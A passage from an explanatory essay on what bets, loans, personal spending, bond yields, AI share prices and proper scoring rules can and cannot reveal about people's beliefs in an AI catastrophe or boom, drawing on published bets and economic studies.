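
| Real discount rate | 13 years (Yudkowsky) | 3.5 years (roughly Colbourn's two bets) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 41% |
| 10% | Any credence | 30% |
| 20% | Any credence | 5% |

Accepting a two-for-one bet therefore does not show that someone thinks doom more likely than not. At an interest rate of 5 percent, Yudkowsky needed a credence in doom of only about 6 percent to accept the bet. Caplan called the 2017 bet primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent a year, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years.

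The optimist has a threshold too, and his credence in doom must be below it. Grilo assumed a real return of 5 percent a year on his investments over the 3.67 years of the bet, so he needed to get back at least 1.2 times what he paid. Colbourn owed him twice what he paid, so he needed at least a 60 percent chance of being repaid. Grilo puts the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, but someone who thought there was a 35 percent chance of doom by the end of 2027 could have made the same bet if he was sure Colbourn would otherwise pay.

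If both men discounted at 5 percent and had no other motive, an observer would learn only that Colbourn's credence was above about 40 percent and Grilo's was below it. Raising the repayment until the pessimist refused would give a more precise estimate. Someone discounting at 5 percent who would promise to repay at most four dollars for each dollar received, 3.5 years later, would have a credence of 1 − 1.186/4, or about 70 percent.

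But both pessimists had other motives. Colbourn wrote in the discussion of his bet that he was about 50 percent confident he would never have to repay, and Grilo adds that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028. By those estimates, and without discounting, Colbourn expected to lose a little money. He also expected his investments to more than double by January 2028 if the world survived, and at that rate of return the bet is attractive even to someone with no fear of AI. He thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much given in 2028. He said his main motive was to show that he was serious.

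Yudkowsky commented on Caplan's post that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. So he asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, hoping that he would lose again and Caplan would win again. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit his "amazing bet-winning abilities". The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the arrangement differed from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't have to be repaid after the end of the world either.

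### Why not take out a loan?

Sumner's question raises a problem for inferring beliefs from these bets. If a bank charges less than the optimist does, the bank loan is better for the pessimist whatever her credence, because she repays neither of them if the world ends. One critic said that instead of betting, Colbourn could have borrowed the €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later.

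The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had reached the same conclusion in *How can I bet on short timelines* (2020). He thought there was a 50 percent chance that the world would pass a "point of no return" by 2030, after which he would have almost no use for money. A commenter suggested that he take $100 from a sceptic and repay $1,000 in 2035. Kokotajlo had already made such a bet, but said a cheap loan was strictly better, because he would owe the bank only about $130.

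Colbourn answered that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no steady income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, but the rate might rise above 15 percent, and the lender could sell his collateral if its price fell. Even at 15 percent, he would have owed about €16,700 on €10,000 after 3.67 years, so he was paying extra for the publicity or for not having to worry about his collateral.

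Another objection is that the money helps the pessimist only if she spends it before the catastrophe, but the optimist wants her to keep enough to repay him. If she locks up $20,000 as security for a payment of $10,000, she could have done better by spending $10,000 of her own. Colbourn replied that he saw about a 50 percent chance that humanity would last beyond five years, so he planned to keep about half of his money anyway and could use it as security. This seems right for someone in his position, but it wouldn't work for a person who was 99 percent sure of doom and meant to spend everything. Her bet would reveal more about her beliefs than Colbourn's did, but an optimist shouldn't lend to her because she would have no money left to repay him.

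Finding a legal form for the security was harder. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, with his house as collateral if necessary, but was told that such a contract would probably be unenforceable. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025), published in March 2025, gives one alternative. Bruce, a pseudonymous donor, gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, with each payment due only if more than a billion people were alive on that date. With no discounting, and the same risk of doom by either date, Colbourn's threshold is one third. The earlier instalment also lets the donor find out sooner whether Colbourn pays his debts. The donor doesn't guarantee that a court would enforce the deed.

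### Should worried people be deep in debt?

Caplan says that people who seriously expected doom would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the last years, but that he has never met a "doomer" who claimed to be doing so. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also point out that anyone who thinks financial markets are wrong about AI can borrow cheaply today.

The rational amount of extra spending depends on the person's credence. Suppose a woman expects to live another 50 years unless AI kills everyone in ten years. She follows Bernoulli's formula, spends only on herself, earns and pays no interest, and can move money freely between years. If her credence in doom is P, her best plan is to spend 50/(50 − 40P) times as much in each of the first ten years as she would without the threat. If the world survives, she must then live on 1−P times that yearly amount.

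| Credence in doom | Extra spending in the first ten years | Cut in later spending if the world survives, compared with no threat |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 19% | 5% |
| 50% | 67% | 17% |
| 90% | 257% | 64% |

Caplan's charge is strong against people who say they are 90 percent sure of a catastrophe, but weak against people who say 5 or even 20 percent, because an observer could easily mistake their extra spending for an ordinary taste for eating out. A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* says that someone who is 95 percent sure should still plan for the other 5 percent, since that is the only case in which she will need her retirement savings. That is a reason for her to keep some savings, but not to keep as much as people who don't expect a catastrophe.

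Another commenter told Kokotajlo that banks rarely lend people much more than they can put up as collateral. A young campaigner with no savings therefore can't spend her future salary now. People with houses and pensions could bring their spending forward more easily.

Inferring disbelief from ordinary behaviour is also risky. *You can't really bet on doom* cites research finding that people who know they will die soon change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. Presumably most of them believe their doctors. Many people who fear AI also want to prevent a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to spend money on campaigns or research rather than on enjoying the time they expect to have left.

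In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests a bet that avoids debt. People worried about an AI catastrophe could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay if share prices collapse. He argues that most bad scenarios include a lesser catastrophe first, when the owner could cash in well before everyone died. He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it kills everyone. If Chivers bet against shares, he would lose money in the first case and be dead in the second.

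Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe next year is 5 percent, and in half of such cases share prices crash early enough for an owner of puts to spend her winnings. She then has a 2.5 percent chance of a payoff she can use, so the puts need to return 40 times their cost to break even, if a dollar is worth the same to her then as now. If she expects the end to come without warning, she shouldn't buy them at any price. Cowen suspects that people who don't buy puts are less worried, deep down, than they say, but they may instead expect a boom and then a sudden end. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, notes that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia". He argues that, for an investor, the opposite of their position is that AI is a bubble.

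### Betting on the cure

In 2026, Simon Lermen proposed that people worried about AI bet Yes on events that would make survival more likely, such as a federal moratorium on new data centres or an agreement on AI between the United States and China. They would win money if the event happens and they expect to live longer, and lose it if the event doesn't happen and they expect to have little time to enjoy it. The other party only needs an opinion about whether the event will happen, not about extinction.

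However, her bets on the policy would not reveal how likely she thinks it is to pass. If her credence is 10 percent and money is worth three times as much to her if the policy passes, the payoff-weight formula gives odds of 1/9 × 3, or 1 to 3, so her fair price is 25 cents. Anyone who read that price as her credence would get a number two and a half times too high.

How far she and others like her would move the price depends on how much money they have. Suppose that all traders have a credence of 10 percent and follow Bernoulli's formula, and that people like her own a quarter of the money. If she and the others like her bet as if their credence were 25 percent, the price is 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 10, or about 14 cents. The error is only about 4 cents, but legislators deciding whether a moratorium is realistic would see a chance more than a third higher than the one every trader believes in.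 Lermen's bettors can find good odds only because the other traders have no such motive.

It isn't even clear that Yes is the right side for everyone. One critic of the proposal saw money as a means of reducing the risk. To someone with that view, money would matter most if the policies were barely adequate or had only just failed, and less if excellent policies had passed or nothing had come close, so she might have trouble deciding which side to take. Another critic pointed out that if someone bets $100 on Yes, opponents who take the other side win $100 by blocking the policy, and that the bettor can't spend the money campaigning for it in the meantime.

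Lermen's argument applies to someone who would save her winnings. A ticket on a moratorium before 2030 may well settle while everyone is alive, so a person who would spend her winnings the next day has no reason to pay more than 10 cents.

An observer who knows her credence in the policy and her price can work out the ratio of the weights. If her credence is 10 percent and she pays 25 cents, and her only reason for overpaying is that she may not live to spend the money, then she thinks survival is three times as likely with the policy as without it. The observer can't tell from this whether she puts the chances at 90 percent and 30 percent or at 3 percent and 1 percent.

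## What do bond yields and AI share prices say about beliefs about AI?

Wagers on an AI catastrophe are rare and small, but investors own tens of trillions of dollars of government bonds whose value to them also depends on AI. For example, a bond might pay $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, whatever happens. That $100 would be useless to its owner after human extinction, worth little to her in an extreme boom, and worth more than it is now if AI had left her poor.

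The bond is therefore equivalent to a bundle of tickets with the same face value, one on each possible future. Investors who expect the money to be of little use when it arrives will pay less for the bond. A lower price means a higher yield, which is the annual return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it pays.

### The interest-rate equation

Let r be the real yield, meaning the yield after inflation. It depends on five things:

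| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Impatience: how much less people value something for each year they must wait |
| g | The yearly growth they expect in their spending |
| V | The variance of that growth, a measure of their uncertainty |
| δ | The yearly chance of extinction |
| γ | Risk aversion: the power with which an extra dollar loses value as spending rises (1 in Bernoulli's formula) |

If growth follows a bell curve and the numbers are small, then

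r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²V.

People who expect to be richer later, or who may not be alive later, have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher yields. Uncertainty about growth lowers yields, because cautious people save more in case growth disappoints. With γ = 2, the last term lowers the yield by less than a tenth of a percentage point if the standard deviation of growth is 2 percentage points, and by 2 points if it is 10.

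### Low rates and long timelines

Faster growth and a higher risk of extinction both raise r. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues used this to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, whether it turned out well or badly. In their example, with impatience of 1 percent, γ of 1 and no uncertainty, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real yield of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. The actual real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, up from below zero in March 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong.

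Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have revised the argument several times, most recently in June 2026. In the November 2023 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, they added evidence that yields rise with expected growth. They used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries. They also recommended watching real yields to forecast AI.

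The evidence on extinction can only be indirect. Studies cited in the 2023 post found that people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results suggest people invest less when they expect to die sooner, even though those very close to death hardly change their everyday spending.

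The jump from 3 to 31 percent assumes that everyone is certain of the boom. A merely possible boom has a much smaller effect, because the bond keeps its value in the futures without one. If there is a chance P that money will be worthless when a bond pays out in T years, the bond's price falls by a fraction P and its yield rises by about −ln(1−P)/T. These are the increases in percentage points:

| Chance that money will be worthless by then | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
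|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.7 |

An extreme boom has almost the same effect as extinction. After 20 years of 30 percent growth, people would spend about 190 times as much as before, and by Bernoulli's formula an extra dollar would be worth 1/190 as much to them.

Chow and colleagues said that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of up to ten years. That seems right if it means that investors in general did not think such timelines likely. A 50 percent chance within ten years would have added about 7 percentage points to the yield, and real yields in their data had never been above 5 percent.

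Bond yields are much weaker evidence against investors holding more moderate beliefs. A 20 percent chance of explosive growth within 30 years adds only 0.7 percentage points to the equation's prediction, which is already off by more than that without AI, since it gives 3 percent when the true figure was 1.6. Ageing populations or a taste for safe investments could explain the shortfall. Chow and colleagues reply that explosive growth would outweigh such influences, but a 20 percent chance of it adds too little to outweigh them.

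### Can a well-informed minority move the rate?

Critics also doubt that investors who foresee transformative AI would bet on it. Suppose an investor expects it in 2035 and sells bonds short, which pays off if bond prices fall. If everyone else comes to expect it only just before it arrives, she will collect her winnings just as money loses its use. For the same reason, nobody would want to take over her position shortly before then, so nobody would want to take it over earlier and pass it on, and so on back to the present. She can benefit from the bet only if many people come to expect transformative AI well before it arrives.

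Investors can often profit before the event they are betting on, though. If the yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about a quarter, and a short seller can spend the profit the next day. People who expected rapid progress in AI have already made a lot of money on Nvidia's shares, because other investors came to share part of their view long before any transformation.

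A harder problem for Chow and colleagues is that a small group has little effect on the interest rate unless it places enormous bets. An investor who expects doom can save less and spend more until she is content with the market rate. If everyone does this and follows Bernoulli's formula, the price of a bond reflects the average credence in survival, weighted by how much each person spends today. Suppose that some people are 50 percent sure of doom within ten years and the rest don't expect it at all. If the worried group accounts for 1 percent of the world's spending, it raises the ten-year yield by 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to notice. If it accounts for 10 percent, the rise is about half a point.

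In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates. Part of the answer may be that Silicon Valley does only a small share of the world's spending. Real yields reflect the beliefs of savers in general more than those of the people who know most about AI.

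Yields have since risen, with long-term US yields reaching multiyear highs by September 2026, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). Savers may have started to expect a boom or a disaster, but company borrowing could also explain the rise. An investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year, and companies are borrowing much of the money for data centres. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) lists several ways in which this borrowing adds to the supply of long-term debt. A larger supply lowers the price of existing bonds, and so raises yields, even if nobody has changed their mind about growth or extinction. MSCI notes that the effect is strongest when AI companies' bonds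 compete directly with the government's for buyers, but that many of the companies' bonds have begun to look less like government debt.

### Yields around model releases

Changes in yields when news about AI arrives may be more informative than the level of yields, which so much else affects. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied these changes in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. US government bond yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They usually began to fall two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

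Sixteen of the 30 release dates were in 2025, so the periods around them overlap. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that divides each day's change in yields among all the nearby releases. To test whether chance could explain the result, they replaced the real dates with random ones from the same years, 5,000 times. In a second test, they kept the real dates and shifted the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This second test doesn't assume that labs choose their dates at random, but they had to leave out releases after early July 2025 for this test.

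They also divided the releases by how forecasts moved on Metaculus, a site where users predict when the first general AI system will arrive. The median predicted date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many kinds of bond. The windows are in trading days before and after the release.

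| | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The fall in yields is concentrated around the releases that made general AI seem closer. In the 15-day window, yields also tended to fall more when a release brought forward the forecast arrival of general AI by more. The evidence is moderately strong, but weaker in the 30-day window, which Andrews and Farboodi prefer. The fall doesn't depend on any single release, although dropping two or three well-chosen dates can make it statistically insignificant. One of the dates, the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1 in March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

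Yields did not rise around the 13 releases that moved the forecast later, although one would expect bad news to raise yields if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

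### What the fall would mean for one typical investor

Yields should rise on news of faster progress if Chow and colleagues' argument is right. If the equation holds, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth, a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, or more uncertainty.

Andrews and Farboodi could test for uncertainty because doubts about long-run growth compound over time, and should therefore lower distant yields more than near ones. They looked at the yields that bond prices imply for the period from 10 to 20 years ahead and found almost no such pattern. These yields fell by about 0.098 points per release, compared with other dates. With γ = 2, that leaves

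2 × (change in g) + (change in δ) = −0.098 points.

If the change is entirely in expected growth, each release lowered it by 0.049 points a year. If the change is entirely in the probability of extreme outcomes, each release lowered that yearly probability by 0.098 points. Any mixture of the two that satisfies the equation fits equally well.

Over 30 releases, these figures add up to a fall of 1.47 points in growth or 2.93 points in yearly risk. The first would remove most of the 2 percent growth that economists usually assume. The second is very hard to believe, because the yearly risk must have started at 2.93 percent or more, which comes to at least 59 percent over 30 years. Few bondholders in 2022 can have thought that the world was more likely than not to end or be transformed in that time. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible and look for other explanations.

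"Extreme outcomes" include both extinction and a world of such plenty that nobody needs money. In either case the stochastic discount factor, M in the prediction-market formula, is zero, so every bond is worthless. Andrews and Farboodi found a way to check whether only the probability of M = 0 changed. If an ordinary bond costs $40, an inflation-linked bond paying out on the same day costs $60, and the chance that money will be worthless by then falls from 10 to 5 percent, both prices should rise by 5.6 percent (0.95/0.90) if nothing else changes. The ratio between them should stay at 2 to 3. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones. Something else must have changed, perhaps expected inflation, though the chance of an extreme outcome may have changed too.

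### Whose spending sets the yield?

The equation treats all investors as one person who shares fully in whatever AI does to the economy. Yields can move very differently if the people who buy government bonds have a different future from everyone else. Suppose that the chance of an AI breakthrough within ten years rises from 20 to 30 percent, and that γ is 2:

| Effect of the breakthrough on bond buyers | Change in the ten-year real yield |
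|---|---|
| They die, along with everyone else | +1.3 points |
| Their spending doubles | +0.9 points |
| Their spending doesn't change | None |
| Their spending falls by 10% | −0.2 points |
| Their spending falls by half | −1.7 points |

The change in belief is the same in every row. In the last two rows, the bond pays when its owners are poor, so they accept a lower yield in exchange for that insurance.

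The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model of this kind. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2 to 11 percent, the yield on safe assets falls almost to zero, and the extra return on shares grows from 6 percent to over 20. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds miss out and may lose income from work. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when AI arrives, and yields instead rise substantially beforehand. So even whether yields rise or fall depends on who ends up with the gains.

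In Ricardo Caballero's explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi also discuss, yields can fall without anyone becoming poorer. The gains from AI go mainly to rich households, which save a larger share of what they have. Some of those savings go into safe bonds, which pushes yields down.

Hanno Lustig and his coauthors Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI makes the US government a safer borrower, because tax revenue rises when growth speeds up but most public spending doesn't. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower ordinary yields by about 0.7 percentage points, though later in the same post they put the fall at about 1 point. Congress could undo this benefit by using the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

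Their explanation requires a far smaller change in belief. They report that, in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, ten-year yields fell by about 0.09 points around 17 releases. If a 0.1-point increase in expected growth lowers yields by 0.7 points, expected growth would have to rise by only about 0.013 points per release to explain that fall. The typical-investor model requires expected growth to fall by 0.049 points.

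However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a government default, which should have fallen if investors had come to see the government as safer. Corporate bond yields fell along with the government's, but Andrews and Farboodi caution that AI news may also affect the safety of companies, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

According to PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, about half of the fall in yields came from a drop in the term premium, the extra return investors want for holding a long-term bond instead of a series of short-term ones. That half could reflect greater demand for long-term bonds, even if expected short-term rates did not change. The drop in the term premium is compatible with Lustig's account, but also with investors wanting more insurance.

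Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects to treating growth as a single number, because economic growth "is not really one thing". AI might give people more of what they already buy, or it might create things that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment for ageing. Someone who expects such a treatment has a good reason to save, however rich she expects to be. In the appendix to their 2026 version, Chow and colleagues accept that yields may stay flat or fall in some models where the variety of goods grows.

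### Open and closed models

Most of the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's sample were of closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a sample of 24 closed models and 23 open ones. The yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around open ones. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero.

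The difference between open and closed releases held up well in his tests, but the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from chance. Open models tend to be weaker, and many are Chinese, but neither performance nor country of origin explained the pattern. The change in the Metaculus forecast didn't explain it either. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around releases that moved the forecast earlier, though the result was less statistically significant.

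Björkegren's result makes it harder to read these movements as beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. Forecasts of general AI shifted by similar amounts around releases of open and closed models, so if timelines were driving yields, both should have moved yields in the same direction. The result also counts against the public-debt explanation, because growth from open models would raise tax revenue too. It fits better with theories about who gains from AI. Profits from a closed model go to a few companies and their shareholders, who may save most of the money, while an open model lets many firms build their own AI systems, which they may borrow to do. Björkegren mentions this borrowing as one of several possible explanations. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since the data cover only 47 releases in under three years.

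### AI shares as insurance

AI companies' share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields as evidence of beliefs about AI. A share in the whole economy costs about 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. Faster growth raises dividends, but it also raises r. Without uncertainty or extinction risk, the ratio of price to dividend is 1/(ρ + (γ−1)g). If γ is 1, growth has no effect on the ratio. If γ is 2 and impatience (ρ) is 1 percent, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent lowers the ratio from 33 to 9. Chow and colleagues preferred bonds for this reason, and because the risk of extinction lowers share prices while a boom may raise them.

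Share prices can still help test explanations for the fall in bond yields. In *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2025) split changes in real yields into changes in growth, uncertainty and pure discounting, and only pure discounting passes fully into share prices. A lower risk of extinction works like pure discounting. If each release had lowered the annual risk by 0.098 percentage points, shares priced at 33 times their dividends should have risen by about 3 percent per release. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly did no better around releases than around random dates, but share prices vary so much that a rise of that size could go undetected.

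High prices for AI shares don't necessarily mean that investors are optimistic. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), people buy them as insurance against losing out to AI. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a sudden breakthrough that makes the economy 50 percent larger. Most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares ordinary investors can't buy, and a typical household's spending falls by a quarter. Dividends on publicly traded AI shares more than triple, while other dividends rise by 20 percent. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from a short outline.

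Chen sets γ at 4, so an extra dollar is worth 3.16 times as much to the household after the breakthrough (1/0.75⁴). AI shares pay most when the household most needs the money, and they cost 26.5 times their dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares. Chen's formulas also give the prices if the same breakthrough, with the same probability, treats the household better:

| Household's spending after the breakthrough | Worth of an extra dollar | AI shares (price/dividend) | Other shares (price/dividend) |
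|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% | 3.16 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| Doesn't change | 1 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Rises by 50%, like the economy | 0.20 | 9.1 | 8.8 |

Investors in all three rows agree on the probability of a breakthrough and its effect on dividends. AI shares are twice as expensive as other shares in the first row and only 4 percent more expensive in the last because the investors differ in how badly they would need the money in a breakthrough.

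Chen offers only loose evidence that real investors behave this way. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth explains part of that. In his model, share prices reveal little about danger. AI shares cost 1.7 times as much as other shares, relative to dividends, whether there is a 0.8 percent yearly chance of a breakthrough and no risk of extinction, or a 1 percent yearly chance and a fifth of breakthroughs kill everyone.

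### Which beliefs can these prices separate?

Bond prices are most useful for ruling out widespread confidence that money will soon be worthless. They can also give some indication of when savers expect that to happen. If savers generally expected it between 10 and 30 years from now, 30-year yields would rise and 10-year yields would barely move. If they expected it much sooner, the largest effect would be on 10-year yields.

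No combination of assets can distinguish a belief in extinction from a belief in limitless plenty. Suppose one investor gives extinction a 20 percent chance, another gives limitless plenty a 20 percent chance, and they agree about everything else. They will pay the same for every bond and share, because each cares only about payments in the other 80 percent of cases.

It is almost as hard to tell whether investors have changed their minds about the probability of a breakthrough or about how it would affect them. If bond buyers expect a breakthrough to cut their spending by 10 percent, the ten-year yield falls by 0.2 percentage points when they raise their estimate of its probability from 20 to 30 percent. The yield falls by the same amount if their estimate stays at 20 percent but they come to expect a 14 percent cut.

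## Can belief be elicited without this distortion?

Governments sell bonds to raise money, so bond prices unsurprisingly measure belief badly. A researcher can instead design a payment solely to measure belief. The standard design is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a risk-neutral forecaster the highest expected payment when she reports her true credence.

The best-known example is the quadratic rule. A forecaster reports a number x as her probability for A. She receives 1 − (1−x)² dollars if A happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't, so a report of 0.8 earns her either 96 cents or 36 cents. If her credence is P, she expects to fall short of a full dollar by

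P(1−x)² + (1−P)x² = (x−P)² + P(1−P).

She can do nothing about the last term, and (x−P)² is zero only when x equals P. The truth is therefore her best report.

A scoring rule removes some of the trouble with bets, since the forecaster faces no opponent who might know more than she does and doesn't have to guess which side an opponent will take. But a scoring rule is still a set of bets. If she raises her report from 0.30 to 0.31, she earns 1.39 cents more if A happens and 0.61 cents less if it doesn't. She would get the same result by paying 0.61 cents for a ticket that pays 2 cents if A happens, a price of 0.305 per unit of payout. A forecaster who moves her report up from zero in effect buys a series of tiny tickets at rising prices, and she should stop when the price reaches the most she would pay.

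So whatever shifts her fair price shifts her report by the same amount. With payoff weights w_A and w_N, her best report is

x = P·w_A / [P·w_A + (1−P)·w_N].

Suppose someone is 40 percent sure of an AI boom in which a dollar would be worth half as much to her. Under any proper scoring rule that pays in dollars, her best report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which is also her fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar in a boom. Changing the rule doesn't help because she ranks the possible reports the same way as someone who is 25 percent sure of the boom and values a dollar equally either way. A researcher could correct for this by paying double in a boom, but only if he knew how much less a dollar would be worth to her then.

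### Paying in chances of a prize

Aversion to risk also biases the quadratic rule. Suppose a forecaster follows Bernoulli's logarithmic formula and has a credence of 0.8. Her best report is about 0.75 if the most she can earn equals what she already owns, and about 0.70 if the payment is all the money she will have. An honest report would pay her 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it doesn't, and she reports a lower number to give up some of the 96 cents for more than 36. In this example, a researcher who raises the payment to make her think harder gets a less honest answer. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, worked out the biases for all proper scoring rules and all risk-averse forecasters. They found "complex distortions" when payments rise, when the forecaster has a stake in the event, and when she can hedge.

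Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoid the effect of risk aversion by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The researcher squares the forecaster's error, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and gives her the prize if the number is larger than the squared error. A report of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if A happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so her chance of winning is 96 percent in the first case and 36 percent in the second. If her credence is 0.8, her overall chance is 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 36 = 84 percent, and any other report lowers it. Since the only possible outcomes are winning the prize and not winning it, she has a reason to maximise that chance whatever her attitude to risk.

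This argument holds only if the prize is worth the same whether or not A happens. If the prize is worth half as much in a boom, the forecaster with a credence of 0.4 will again report 0.25. Someone whom the event would make poor will report too high a probability for it, for the same reason that she would overpay for a ticket on it.

### Stakes the researcher cannot see

In *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1995), Edi Karni and Zvi Safra were pessimistic about whether a cleverer payment scheme could also reveal her other stakes. Their result concerns a person who maximises expected utility but whose stake in the event, if any, the experimenter can't observe.

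Suppose that every extra $10,000 a woman owns halves the value to her of another dollar. Suppose also that she will lose $10,000 if A happens. A payment of any size is then worth twice as much to her in that outcome as it would be without the loss. If her credence in A is 1/2, she will respond to any schedule of payments exactly as she would with a credence of 2/3 and no stake. A researcher therefore can't tell these two cases apart by changing the payment formula or the size of the prize.

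*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) proposes two methods. The first infers a person's stakes from choices she makes before being asked about her beliefs. The second assumes that money can make her life only so good or so bad. A large enough prize should then have nearly the same value to her whatever she has at stake, and so should a large enough fine, though few laboratories could offer either. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) presents a design for people who value money differently in different outcomes. Since almost any belief fits the same bets, such a design needs some assumption about how values compare between outcomes, and its results depend in large part on that assumption.

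### Stakes the researcher creates

Experimenters often create the stake themselves by having people play a game and also predict how it will go. Suppose a player earns $10 if her partner cooperates and another $10 if she correctly predicts what he will do. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he'll cooperate. If she predicts cooperation, she has a 60 percent chance of $20 and otherwise gets nothing. If she predicts the opposite, she gets $10 either way. A cautious player may well give up $2 on average for that certainty, and the researcher will then wrongly record that she expects him not to cooperate.

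The usual precaution is to pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, so that winnings from one can't make up for losses in the other. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) compared ordinary experiments with a design that in theory removes every opportunity to hedge. Hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent. When it was easy to see and worth taking, many subjects took it, and some changed how they played because they expected others to hedge. This is reassuring about most laboratory games, but less so about bets on AI, because a software engineer, for example, probably already knows that AI puts her salary at risk.

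Random payment doesn't solve a related problem, which arises when a person controls the event she is predicting. A quiz might pay $1 for a right answer and up to $3, under the quadratic rule, for stating how likely the answer is to be right. A contestant who is 60 percent sure of her best answer expects 60 cents for the answer and $2.28 for the statement, a total of $2.88. If she instead picks an answer she knows is wrong and states a probability of zero, she is sure to get $3. Paying for one part at random halves both totals, so the wrong answer still pays more. Pęski and Stewart identify the conditions under which a researcher can pay for honest beliefs without distorting the other choice (*Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, 2025). They note that hiding the question about beliefs until the subject has made her choice is unlikely to work when the experiment has several rounds.

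### People who understand the payment

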